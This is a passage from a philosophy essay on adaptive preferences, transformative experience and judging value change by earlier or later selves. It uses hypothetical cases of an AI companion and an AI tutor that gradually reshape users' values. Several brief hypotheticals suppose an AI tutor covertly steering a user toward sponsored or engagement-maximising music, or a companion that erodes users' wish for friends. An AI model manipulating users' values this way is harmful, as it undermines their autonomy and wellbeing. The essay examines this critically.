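Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, offers a partial solution by separating preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own interests from those that are a poor guide to just policy. A wheelchair user may be right that her life is going well, and the town should still build ramps. It can justify them without calling her irrational or mistaken about her own life. But this distinction helps mainly with policy. Whether her life would be better if she could walk is a separate question, and Barnes is right that pointing to her adaptation does not answer it.

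### Friendship and string quartets

The companion case probably meets two of Khader's conditions. The woman's preference for the companion began when she knew nobody in the city, and she would probably not have formed it with her old friends nearby. It is harder to say whether the preference is inconsistent with her basic flourishing.

Nussbaum's list protects the opportunity for friendship, which the woman has so far but does not use, since her colleagues have been inviting her to dinner. She may lose it, because people stop inviting someone who always says no, and company was already becoming more of an effort for her. If she could no longer make a friend even if she wanted to, Nussbaum could object however content she was. Losing a capability is only one possible sign of harm, but it does not depend on which self we ask.

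Barnes's warning applies here too. We cannot show that the woman fails to flourish just by pointing out that she has no close human friends, since the question is whether a person can live well without them. Some people seem to live well mostly alone. The woman also has an advantage over the women in Andhra Pradesh, who had known only one way of life before the programme, because she has lived both with friends and with the companion. If their unwillingness to go back counts in favour of clean water, her unwillingness to go back should count for something too.

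Breakey suggests that we might identify basic needs by finding the point at which people can no longer adapt. People who go without something they need still want it, but they become resigned and come to believe that their wants don't matter. On this view, the woman's contentment is some evidence that the companion gives her what she needs, or that she needs friends less than we suppose. Sen would not accept this so quickly, because he thinks people can become content even with hunger, and nobody would stop counting food as a basic need for that reason.

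Khader would have somebody talk to her, because her quiet evenings at home would look the same from the outside whatever her reasons. She might say that her job exhausts her, that her colleagues are dull and that she would rather rest, which would be a trade-off and perhaps a sensible one. Or she might say that she would like friends but doubts that anyone would want to be friends with her now.

The music case is easier. The man can still do everything he could do before, and he now hears things in music that he used to miss. His love of the quartets doesn't conflict with his basic flourishing, so it fails Khader's first condition and is not adaptive. If he had given up all his friends to listen to them, it might meet that condition. The verdict would be the same if the tutor had taught him to love dance music, so it doesn't depend on the prestige of string quartets.

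### Changes of taste that cost no capability

Suppose another user loves string quartets, and over two years her AI tutor leads her to prefer advertising jingles. She is happy, her hearing and social life are unaffected, and she could still listen to a quartet whenever she liked. A list of capabilities gives us no grounds for objecting, but many people would still feel that she had lost something.

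Nussbaum's list of capabilities sets a minimum, so it can support the claim that some contented people are badly off. But it cannot rank the lives above that minimum, and it leaves open whether a change of taste was good for the person. This limit is acceptable for her purposes, because the list is a basis for constitutional guarantees, and a constitution should not tell people what music to like.

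Practical reason, which is on the list, might cover such changes when the influence is hidden. If a record company had secretly paid for the jingles, the tutor would have been interfering with her ability to work out for herself what is worth her time. That seems a fair complaint, but it concerns how her taste changed, and it does not apply if the tutor told her everything and she gladly went along. To call her new taste a loss in that case, we would have to side with the self who loved quartets or argue that quartets are simply better than jingles. Nussbaum designed her list so that people could go on disagreeing about that.

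## Experiences that change what a person values

Someone who used to love string quartets and now loves jingles has no third set of tastes with which to compare the old and new ones. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks people face a similar difficulty beforehand, when they decide whether to have a child, emigrate or join the army. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019) retells her best-known example, in which Dracula offers a person the chance to become a vampire, tonight or never. Friends who have accepted tell her that they love it, and that she would have to become a vampire to understand why.

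### Paul's two kinds of transformation

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it is of a kind the person has never had before, so she can learn what it is like only by having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry gives the example of a first taste of Vegemite, which probably changes nothing else about the person. A personally transformative experience changes a core preference, or how someone understands the kind of person she is. In Paul's strict sense, a transformative experience changes a person in both ways, and the epistemic change often leads to the personal one. For example, a new parent discovers what the bond with a child is like, and the discovery changes what she cares about.

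Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has trouble with such experiences. The usual rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. The encyclopedia's example is a $100 bet that wins $105 if a football team with a 50% chance of winning does so. The bet is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50 on average, compared with $0 for not betting. A more cautious person might keep her money to avoid the worst outcome. Either way, the person choosing needs to know what winning and losing are worth to her.

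Paul's argument about having a child runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally in the ordinary way, a person must put a value on each outcome from her own point of view.
2. If she cares what being a parent would be like for her, the value of becoming one depends on that.
3. She cannot know what it would be like until she is a parent.
4. So she cannot work out the value, and the calculation cannot begin.
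5. Becoming a parent will also change what she values. Even if she could fill in the missing number, she would not know whether to use the values she has now or the ones she will have.

The second step limits the argument, since someone who has a child out of religious duty, without asking how it will feel, can avoid the problem. The fifth step doesn't depend on ignorance of what the experience is like, as Edna Ullmann-Margalit illustrates with a story in *Big Decisions* (2006). A man put off having children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. Eventually he had a child, became boring in exactly the way he had foreseen, and was happy. His forecast was right, but it is still unclear whether he made the right choice, because he would have judged it differently before and after the change.

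### Asking people who have already changed

The third step has drawn the most criticism. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling already has some idea of what parenthood is like. Sharadin (2015) thinks reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. People know that babies cost money and interrupt sleep, and many have been poor and tired before. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that people can often use such similarities to past experiences to estimate how much they would like a new one.

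Paul replied to Harman that if the years with the sibling taught her what parenthood is like, parenthood would not be transformative for her. This is consistent, but it means we can't tell from the type of experience alone whether Paul's problem arises. It may arise for an only child but not for her neighbour.

Another reply is that people can choose an experience rationally without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, although none of them can describe it. Looking inside seems perfectly rational. By the same reasoning, a woman unsure about motherhood could consult surveys of mothers, and the person considering Dracula's offer could ask the vampires.

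The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that such figures are difficult to apply to oneself. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural does not know that her own chance is one half. With parenthood, nobody may know which differences between people matter, so a particular person may not be able to work out her chances even from plentiful statistics.

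Paul grants in her *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) that good testimony can supply the missing value and that people should listen to it, but she thinks it still leaves things out. One could tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if he gains his sight, and he still would not know what seeing green is like. He may want to know because he will lose skills he has spent a lifetime acquiring if he has the operation, and he has to decide whether sight is worth that loss.

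Her other answer goes back to the fifth step. Even if everyone who had a frontal lobotomy were content afterwards, that would be no reason to have one, because the operation produces the contentment. Likewise, if becoming a vampire makes people glad to be vampires, their gladness is not an independent check on whether the choice was right for the human who made it. Public Discourse (2023) quotes the philosopher Agnes Callard making a related point about looking at one's future in a crystal ball. Checking whether the future self is smiling would not help, since she may not care about smiling all the time.

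The lobotomy is a persuasive example partly because we already know that it damages the brain. Parents can still remember and weigh their old lives, and some say they regret the change, so their reports are better evidence than those of people whose condition guarantees approval. Paul's comparison shows that contentment afterwards can't settle the matter alone, but it doesn't show that testimony from people who have changed is generally worthless.

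Paul's own solution is for a person to ask whether she wants to discover who she would become, rather than which life would be more enjoyable. In a review of *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist (2015) explains that this discovery must be valuable whether the experience turns out well or badly. Someone who prefers to stay as she is can decline just as rationally. One objection is that wanting this discovery seems a poor reason to have a child, who has interests too. Another is that Paul's question doesn't help a person choose between two new lives, since both would bring a discovery.

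### Opting and drifting

All of this assumes that people know they face a choice. Ullmann-Margalit had already questioned that assumption in the 1980s. *Opting* says that a person opts when a decision is likely to transform their beliefs and values, they cannot reverse it, and they know both facts when they decide. They also continue to judge how their life has gone against the option they rejected. Edward VIII opted when he gave up the throne to marry. Converts change as much, but they feel they have no choice.

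A person who is drifting knows that she is making decisions but doesn't realise that any of them is big. She can see only in retrospect that together they shaped her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who describe people becoming locked into a career or a marriage through a series of small commitments. They also report a study in which many lawbreakers had reached a life of crime without ever deciding on one. Ullmann-Margalit contrasts Anna Karenina, who opts for an adulterous affair, with Effi Briest, the heroine of Theodor Fontane's novel, who drifts into one.

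An informed onlooker may see that a decision is big when the person making it does not. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that in some of these cases the person is deceiving herself by ignoring signs of where she is heading. That would be a harsh judgment on the woman in the companion case, because one evening at home is a very small sign and hardly anyone could have observed all of those evenings.

Small steps can also be a sensible way to approach a big decision. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that someone unsure about marrying could live with her partner first, and that an academic with an offer from abroad could begin by teaching there for a term. From the outside, these steps resemble drifting, but the academic knows what she is trying out and has a date on which to decide whether to continue.

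Even a deliberate trial can change the person who is supposed to judge its results. After a year of living together, the woman may value her partner's company partly because she has built her life around it. The encyclopedia makes a similar observation about love, which can transform people through a long series of coffees and dinners, though no single one transforms them. It also raises the question of whether each step could be rational even if making the whole change at once could not. Perhaps each step could, but that doesn't guarantee that the person would have had reason to choose the final result.

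### Aspiring to a value one does not yet have

Callard thinks Paul and Ullmann-Margalit both focus too much on the moment of decision. People who become parents have often spent years imagining parenthood, reading about it and watching other people's children. Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration, which means working to acquire a value one does not yet fully grasp.

A review of *Aspiration* in The Philosophical Quarterly describes one of Callard's examples, a student named Gina who wonders whether to take a music appreciation course. Gina doesn't much value classical music, but she has caught glimpses of something in it and is dissatisfied with caring so little. She can't give a music lover's reason for listening, because she doesn't appreciate the music yet. Wanting an easy grade would be an ordinary reason to take the course, but not a reason to learn to love music. Callard says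 that Gina acts on a proleptic reason, a provisional one that she expects to replace with a better one as she learns. Gina can act rationally on her idea of what makes the music good even though she knows it is inadequate.

Aspiration is something a person does. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Aspiration*, Callard distinguishes it even from taking a drug to reduce one's craving for cigarettes. The smoker changes herself to get something she already wants, whereas Gina comes to want what she is working towards partly through her efforts to stay awake and attentive at concerts.

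It can be hard to tell whether someone is aspiring. Thomason (2019), in a review of Callard's book, imagines going to yoga classes in the hope of coming to like yoga. For a while, she might not know whether she felt relaxed or was only telling herself so. She also describes someone who gets up early to exercise because no other time is free, then starts waking early on other days, and eventually realises she has become a morning person. This person can say what is good about early mornings, but she never set out to value them. Thomason suspects that many real transformations are like this, and that philosophers overestimate how often people plan them.

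### Which of these AI-induced drift resembles

The woman with the companion resembles Thomason's morning person, and resembles Ullmann-Margalit's drifter even more. She decided each evening whether to go out, but never thought she was deciding whether to have friends. Paul's suggestion about discovery cannot justify her change, because she did not choose to find out who she would become. If she had wanted to learn what life with an AI companion was like and had set a date to compare it with her old life, she would have been following Ullmann-Margalit's small-step strategy.

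Paul's work is still relevant to her case, because the woman who arrived in the city had little idea what two years with the companion would be like. The prospect might have horrified her partly because she imagined being lonely. Two years later she knows more about that life, but her contentment, like the vampires' gladness, isn't independent evidence that the change was good.

The man in the music case asked for lessons, so he was trying to learn something, but unlike Gina he did not want to love difficult music. He probably drifted at first. Callard allows that people sometimes find they have been aspiring for a while without having decided to, and this could describe his second year. By then he might have been returning to a quartet because he sensed he was missing something in it. If so, his change was partly his own work, although he had not planned it.

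Having a tutor does not count against that. Callard, quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, calls aspirants "characteristically needy people" because they know that their own understanding of the value falls short. Gina needs a teacher to show her what to listen for, but this need also makes her easy to mislead. If an AI tutor steered her towards music that merely kept her using the app, she would have trouble noticing, because she has agreed to distrust her present taste. Callard holds that people can aspire only to something good, so on her view Gina would not have been aspiring if the music turned out to be worthless. That may be right, but it would not help Gina tell during the lessons whether the music was worthwhile.

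### Terlazzo's would-be lawyer

Drifters and aspirants can both end up with values that make going back unattractive. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that acquiring such values can change what is good for them. By "prudentially bad" she means bad for the person's own well-being, leaving aside morality and justice. She concludes that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person before she forms it and good for her once she has it.

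Her example is a would-be lawyer who becomes a stonemason. To fill in some details, suppose that the law schools where she lives do not admit women and that a local mason offers her work. She takes it because it is what she can get. Over twenty years she learns to read stone, trains apprentices and comes to see the town through what she has built and repaired. The law now seems to her a dull way to spend a life. With the following numbers, invented for illustration, we can measure how well each life would go for her:

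- as a lawyer, with the values she would have acquired as a lawyer: 9
- as a stonemason, with a stonemason's values: 7
- as a lawyer, with a stonemason's values: 4

At eighteen, she is not yet a lawyer or a stonemason. Either career would transform her, but becoming a lawyer would leave her at 9 and becoming a stonemason would leave her at 7, so it is bad for her to be pushed towards stonemasonry. At forty, she already has a stonemason's values, and she would fall from 7 to 4 if the law schools opened and somebody moved her into an office. Terlazzo's two verdicts are consistent because the first compares two transformations that are still ahead of her, while the second compares two occupations for the person she has become.

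The second verdict doesn't excuse the law schools either, because at forty she still has a life worth 7 when she could have had one worth 9. She can resent that without wanting to change her trade.

### Five theories of well-being

Terlazzo argues that both verdicts hold under all the most widely defended theories of well-being. The stonemason's case shows how this might work and where it is harder to accept.

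Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The stonemason enjoys her trade and would be bored in an office. At eighteen, though, she could have expected more enjoyment from a career in law, because she would have come to love that work too and it would not have ruined her knees. Hedonists can easily accept both that she is better off as a stonemason now and that law would have been the better choice at eighteen. How her tastes arose matters to them only if it affects how she feels.

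According to desire theorists, people are well off when they get what they want. Suppose a woman wanted to practise law at eighteen but now, at forty, wants to work stone and does. Desire theorists can say that she is well off, but that a career in law would have been better for her. Both careers might have satisfied the desires that came with them, but only law would also have satisfied her ambition at eighteen, so it would have satisfied more of her desires over her whole life. This assumes that her abandoned ambition still counts. If a desire counts only when she still has it at the time it is satisfied, the two careers might be equally good for her.

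The authentic-satisfaction theory is a more demanding test. L. W. Sumner, its best-known defender, holds that a person is well off if she is satisfied with her life and that satisfaction is informed and autonomous. He added these conditions largely because of people who are content with deprivation. The first verdict is easy to support, since the schools' rules interfered with a choice that was hers to make. The second depends on whether satisfaction can become autonomous if it began with an unfair restriction. It seems it can if she knows why she became a stonemason, is angry about the law schools, and still thinks on reflection that the work is worth doing. If its origin alone disqualified her satisfaction, few people's would qualify, since most careers begin with whatever happened to be open.

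Ideal-desire theories go by what her idealized self would want. In Peter Railton's version, the test is what that self would want her actual self to want. Her idealized self at forty might advise her to stay with the stone, because knowing everything about the law would not by itself give her a lawyer's interests, while her idealized self at eighteen might advise her to fight for a place at law school. The advice might be the same at both ages if full information had to include what it is like to love the law, but that requirement raises the same difficulty as the man's string quartets.

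Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. A preference can still change what is good for someone on this view, because she may build her life around it. The stonemason's achievements are in stone and her friends are in the workshop, and she would start law at forty with neither. So masonry now gives her more of what is on the list than law would, even though a legal career would once have offered her more. This argument works because masonry and law are both ways of achieving something. It would not work for the malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, because eating last and least would not nourish a woman however central it became to her sense of herself.

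### From central to good

An activity is not good for a person merely because it is central to who they are. This weakens the second verdict, which gets much of its appeal from the thought that stonemasonry is now central to who she is. A man may build his friendships, daily routine and reputation around the racetrack and gamble away all his earnings there. Gambling is then as central to him as stonemasonry is to her, but it is still bad for him on most of the five theories.

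Losing something is worse for a person when it is central to her life. If somebody closed the track, the gambler would lose his friends and his standing along with his bets, and he might be worse off for years. In the numerical example, this loss lowers the value of the alternative from 9 to 4 without raising the value of what the person has. A life worth 5 is better than an alternative worth 4, but it may still be a poor life. This objection does not refute Terlazzo's comparative claim that the object of an adaptive preference can become better for someone than the alternative would now be. But to show that the preference is good for her in any fuller sense, we need to point to something else, such as the pleasure she takes in the work or the skill she has gained.

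The comparison with 4 also assumes that her values will stay as they are. At forty, as at eighteen, the stonemason has not formed a lawyer's preferences. If the schools open, she could retrain, spend some miserable years and perhaps come to love the law, ending at 8. Her present self would then also be a self before a transformation, and Terlazzo's first verdict might apply to her again. Whether masonry is now best for her depends on how long the second change would take, how much it would hurt and how likely it is to succeed. After twenty years in the craft, she should probably keep it.

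The answer is less clear for the woman in the companion case. Her preference is two years old, and she once knew how to enjoy company. A dinner with colleagues tomorrow would probably be worse for her than an evening with the app, and the second verdict rests on that comparison. But after twenty dinners, she might again enjoy seeing friends, as she did for most of her life. It is also unclear whether the companion has become central to who she is or whether she is just used to it.

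These questions affect when outsiders should step in. On standard accounts, adaptive preferences are always bad for people, so intervening always makes them better off, according to Virginia Tech's announcement of a 2019 talk, *Rosa Terlazzo Speaks on Adaptive Preference Interventions*. If Terlazzo is right, an intervention that would have helped the would-be lawyer at eighteen could harm her at forty, when she is a stonemason. An outsider could at least find out when she took the job. In the companion case, encouraging the woman to find friends would plainly have helped her at first and might later take away something she has come to value, but no particular evening marks the change.

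## Judging by the earlier self

No particular evening marks the change in the companion case, but there was a last day before the woman installed the app. One argument for judging by the values she held that day starts from consent:

1. Nobody should change what a person values without that person's consent.
2. Consent has to come before the influence, because the influence may itself produce any consent that comes later.
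3. Only the values the person held beforehand are untouched by the influence.
4. So the earlier self should judge whether the change was acceptable.

Even if all the premises are true, this conclusion is limited, because consent bears on whether someone was entitled to do something to a person, not on whether it did her any good. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation cures him, and a patient who does consent may still end up worse off.

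The first premise also leaves open what the person must consent to. The woman chose to install the app, and the man in the music case asked for lessons. Both changes were acceptable if agreeing to the influence is enough, but neither was if they had to agree to the result. A middle position is that consent covers the risks a person knows about, so a company that knew its companion made people less interested in their friends would have to tell users this before they signed up.

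### Consent after the fact

*The Duty Against Paternalism* rejects the second premise. It argues that a concerned person may sometimes intervene without consent, because consent can come afterward. Someone who pulls a stranger back from an unsafe bridge, for example, can expect thanks. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* adds that if the stranger resents the rescue, stopping him again would be wrong, but the first rescue was still justified as long as nobody knew he would object.

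The stranger presumably wanted to stay alive both before and after the rescue, so his thanks express a value that the rescuer did not give him. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes an intervention that does change the person's values. He imagines that he is firmly against adopting a child because he would have less time for his friends and the evening club he helps run for disabled adults. His government secretly uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on him until he adopts. He comes to love the child, and he is glad when he learns what the government did. The government's methods pass Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's proposed test for such nudges, which requires people to be happy with both the decision and how someone influenced it, but the methods still seem incompatible with his autonomy.

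The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Later approval can justify an intervention if the approval rests on values that the intervention did not change. This condition doesn't neatly separate the constructed cases, because the man can say that he always wanted to learn about music, and the woman can say that she always wanted not to be lonely.

### Influences on the earlier self

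One reply to the third premise is that other people shaped the earlier values too. Baumann (2008) writes in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* that, on most recent accounts, a person's relationships and social environment affect her autonomy, and that on some accounts they help it develop. If so, the earlier self's authority can't depend on freedom from outside influence, because nobody has that.

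A defender can answer that the earlier values only need to be independent of the particular influence we are judging. A juror has prejudices from her upbringing, but we would still prefer her to one the defendant has paid. This answer defends the premise, although an independent judge may still be ignorant, as the man was about string quartets. It will also be harder to use for people who have talked with AI systems since childhood, because similar systems may already have shaped the values they held before they installed a particular app.

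### The Russian nobleman

If the earlier self has authority, perhaps that self can bind the later one. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

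Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to him. A general who orders an attack at dawn, and tells his troops to ignore any later order, can still call it off. So the wife can regard herself as bound only if the man now asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit thinks she could reasonably see it that way. On his view, the psychological connections that matter in survival, such as memories and character traits, can be stronger or weaker. Where they are weak, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. She loved the young man and may feel loyal to him as people do to the dead.

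Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away his inheritance, since one self cannot bind another by a promise. Twenty years will have changed the wife as well, so she may no longer be the self who promised. And if her husband's change of ideals amounts to his death, she is his widow, and the document does not provide for widows. Beck also points out that the husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories and character, so he keeps some right to release her.

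The first objection is the most damaging. The young man can dispose of the land only if he is the same person as its future owner, but then he cannot stop the owner from changing his mind. BMJ's *Advance decisions in dementia* (2018) warns that if we treated earlier and later selves as different persons, we would have little claim to our own property from one minute to the next.

Dowie accepts Parfit's account of identity but argues that advance refusals of medical treatment can still be binding, because they resemble contracts such as life insurance policies. This may work when the person who made the arrangement can no longer object, but the Russian is alive, sane and objecting. The woman with the companion has an even stronger case for objecting, because she has presumably kept her memories and most of her character, and so hardly counts as a new self.

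### Whether past desires still count

Even if an earlier self can't bind a later one, her desires might still give the later self a reason to act. Parfit sets aside desires that are conditional on their own persistence, such as wanting to swim when the moon rises, provided one still wants to by then. Many desires have no such condition. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would still want this later. Then he lost the desire, without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. It is hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write poems.

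He also imagines working for fifty years to save Venice, paying regularly into a fund for it, and then losing all concern for the city because of a new passion. If all his desires counted equally no matter when he had them, and strong ones counted for more the longer they lasted, it might be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he will never care about Venice again.

Parfit was arguing against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to the desires of their whole life, but his examples also count against judging by the earlier self. In her first week, the woman's wish for friends was unconditional, like the wish to be a poet in Parfit's example. If she no longer has that wish, having once had it seems a weak reason to go out to dinner tonight.

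Past desires seem to matter even less if a person has changed her mind about what is worth wanting, because she now rejects the ideals they rested on. Parfit makes an exception for changes that we regard as a corruption. He remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected work. Someone who believes that her judgement has declined in this way should give more weight to what she used to think. But someone who believes this still partly agrees with her earlier self, and the woman doesn't. An onlooker who calls the woman's change a corruption needs some reason beyond the fact that her earlier self would have called it one.

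The principle that people should act on the values they currently hold also gives the earlier self no special authority. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit thinks the man should give priority to the ideals he accepts now. By the same reasoning, in twenty years he should give priority to the ideals he accepts then.

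### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors and families face a conflict between earlier and later selves when someone has written an advance directive, which gives instructions for her care in case she loses the ability to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and does not want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. Once she has it, she no longer cares about her intellect and enjoys gardening and listening to music.

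The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would give authority to the competent woman who wrote the directive. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that we respect people's choices, even those we think are bad for them, because autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. The reason can't just be that people know their own interests best, because we also let people smoke when they think they would be better off stopping. A competent person may care about how her whole life goes, including any years with dementia, so her decision about those years still counts after she has lost capacity. Dworkin accepts the harsh result that if a patient with dementia pleads for treatment he once refused, his right to autonomy requires doctors to deny it, though they may have other reasons to provide it.

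The law professor Rebecca Dresser gives more weight to the patient's present interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a decision made now can affect only the present and the future, so it is too late to serve interests the patient used to have. Dworkin replies that some interests do not depend on anyone experiencing their satisfaction. For example, a sailor who loved his boat has an interest in its preservation, and people can still preserve it for his sake after he dies. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Advance Care Planning*, she adds that people are poor at predicting the quality of life with dementia.

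Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that patients with dementia can still form interests of the kind the sailor had. In her encyclopedia entry, she distinguishes being able to value something from being able to act on that value. A patient with a failing memory may care deeply about her family but be too confused to arrange a visit from them. Jaworska holds that this capacity to value gives the patient's present wishes authority over her earlier ones, and that whoever makes decisions for her should help her act on her present wishes.

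### When the later self is competent

Users of AI systems are normally competent, and competence makes a large difference in Dworkin's own examples. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one, and who then pleads for one when he needs it to survive. If the man is in his right mind, Dworkin would give him the transfusion, even knowing that the man will be appalled tomorrow, because the plea is a new exercise of his autonomy. If an accident has deranged the man and he would be appalled on recovering, Dworkin thinks giving him the transfusion would violate his autonomy.

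So Dworkin would not let the woman's first-week self overrule her now. Dresser's and Jaworska's arguments favour her present self too, since she has interests in the life she leads and still has values of her own. She also never decided what should happen if she came to prefer the companion, and Dworkin requires an actual past decision that took the circumstances into account, not a guess about what someone would have chosen. We know she would have deleted the app if someone had shown her this life, but nobody did.

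Her earlier self might keep some authority if the app clouded her judgement. Parfit gives the example of someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. If the woman craved the companion as a smoker craves cigarettes, a limit she set while calm might outrank what she wants during a craving. But we would need evidence of the craving. A change of values alone can't show that her judgement is clouded, because by that standard every religious convert would count as incompetent.

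### What autonomy requires when values change

Pettigrew thinks philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy, and he sets out problems without claiming to solve them. Many accounts hold that a preference is autonomous if the person would endorse it on reflection, but what a person would endorse changes along with her preferences. An addict may count as autonomous if people only have to endorse a preference while they have it, but many people who come to love being parents will not count if they have to endorse it beforehand.

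It is also unclear whether we should respect the autonomy of the whole person or of each self. In Pettigrew's example, he wants at one o'clock to spend five minutes on social media, but knows that once he has logged on he will want thirty. He could install an app that logs him off after five. The app would remove an option his 1:05 self would choose, and many theorists think that removing options reduces autonomy. But the person as a whole may still be directing his life in a way he will largely endorse.

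The time limit is easy to defend because the temptation soon passes. But if the woman had set a permanent limit in her first week with the companion, she would now be living under a rule she no longer accepts. This would be lock-in, holding a person to the values they had at one moment. A limit she could remove after waiting a few days would be better, since it would protect her from a passing impulse and still let her change her mind. Pettigrew's approach to choosing gives weight to the preferences of several selves, not only the earliest one.

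### The verdict on both cases

None of this changes the earlier self's verdicts, which go against both the music lessons and the companion. Even if the man was mistaken about what his new evenings would be like, that may not separate the cases, because the woman may have been mistaken too if she pictured herself lonely. Correcting their mistakes might change only one verdict, but we would then be consulting their idealized selves rather than their earlier ones.

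We could also ask the earlier self about the kind of influence instead of the result. Before his first lesson, the man might have agreed to let a tutor broaden his taste, but he would have refused to spend most of his free evenings on music he found ugly. The woman might have agreed to an app that made her happier on her own, but she would have refused one that made her stop wanting friends. In each case, both descriptions fit the same two years, so the earlier self's answer depends on which one we offer.

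## Judging by the later self

The later self approves of both changes. One reason to trust the woman and the man now is that they have lived with both the old values and the new ones, while their earlier selves could only guess what the new ones would be like. Another is that they have to live with the result. If somebody talks the woman into a series of dinners she doesn't enjoy, she has to sit through them, and her earlier self, who would have been pleased, is no longer there to benefit.

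These reasons support different conclusions. Having to live with the result is a reason to let the woman decide how to spend tonight, but it doesn't show that the past two years did her good. To judge that, we would have to rely on what she knows, which is less complete than it seems. She remembers evenings with friends, but as someone who now finds company an effort. The man is better able to judge, because he can play one of his old songs and compare.

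### The "as judged by themselves" test

Economists and lawyers have argued about later approval in connection with nudges. A nudge steers people by changing how their options are presented, without removing any. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at the front of its display. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

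They did not specify whether people should judge before the nudge or after it. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, addresses this by sorting cases into three classes:

- The person already has a clear preference, and the nudge helps him act on it. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages.
- The person has a problem with self-control and knows it. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and graphic pictures on cigarette packets finally make him quit.
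- The person would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge itself creates the preference. Mary starts out by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and likes it best. In a parallel world she starts out in an expensive plan with better cover, and likes that one best.

Luke and Ted welcome their nudges both before and after, so it doesn't matter when we ask them. Mary will approve of whichever plan she gets. Sunstein also describes Jonathan, who liked making phone calls while driving until vivid warnings put him off. Now he can't imagine why anyone does it. Unlike Mary, he had a preference beforehand, and the nudge reversed it. The companion and music cases resemble his, except that the change took two years.

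Sunstein concludes that for people like Mary, the test can rule out some nudges but can't show which of the others is best. If an employer rearranges the cafeteria and a customer ends up with salads she dislikes, the nudge fails the test. If she would be equally happy with salads or her old high-calorie lunches, somebody has to ask directly which is better for her, or find out what well-informed people pick when they choose actively. Sunstein admits it may not be comforting to rely on approval that a nudge has produced, and he quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. He still thinks it matters whether people approve afterwards.

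### Sugden's objection

Sunstein was replying to the economist Robert Sugden, who argued in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) that Thaler and Sunstein use "as judged by themselves" in two senses. Sometimes they mean a judgment that people hold even while they fail to act on it. In one of their stories, Thaler takes away a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests are filling up on, and the guests thank him. Sugden agrees that these guests wanted the nudge but thinks most of the cases in *Nudge* are different.

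At other times they mean what people would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Sugden gives the example of Bill, who has eaten a fatty diet for years and believes it is sensible. An expert may be right that the diet is bad for Bill's heart, but that is the expert's judgment, not Bill's. Sugden also doubts that people have hidden true preferences for experts to recover, since a customer who makes no errors might still take whatever is at the front of the display.

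Sunstein answered that he and Thaler accept a mild form of paternalism and had never tried to escape the charge. The test limits what the paternalist may aim at, much as a driver chooses the destination and a GPS device finds a better route than the driver would. He also thinks self-control problems are common, because 70% of the roughly 200 people he surveyed online said they had one. Sugden criticized the survey for first telling people that many others believe they have such a problem. He suggested looking at how many people use tools to restrain themselves. One British betting firm offered its 2.7 million online users a button for locking themselves out, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week.

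Sugden's (2017) more important reply, in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, concerns what people think after a nudge. He uses Sunstein's example of Thomas, whose doctor persuades him to have an operation by stressing what he could lose without it. Thomas is happy with his decision. But if he reads a website just before surgery that stresses the risks, he may wish he had refused. Since his judgment depends on how someone describes the choice, we can't use it to decide how the doctor should have described it.

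This objection may not apply to slow drift. If the woman prefers her companion at home, at work and at her sister's wedding, her preference doesn't depend on the setting as Thomas's does. But this is only mildly reassuring, because an influence that had changed her thoroughly would also make her approve in every setting.

### When people would be happy either way

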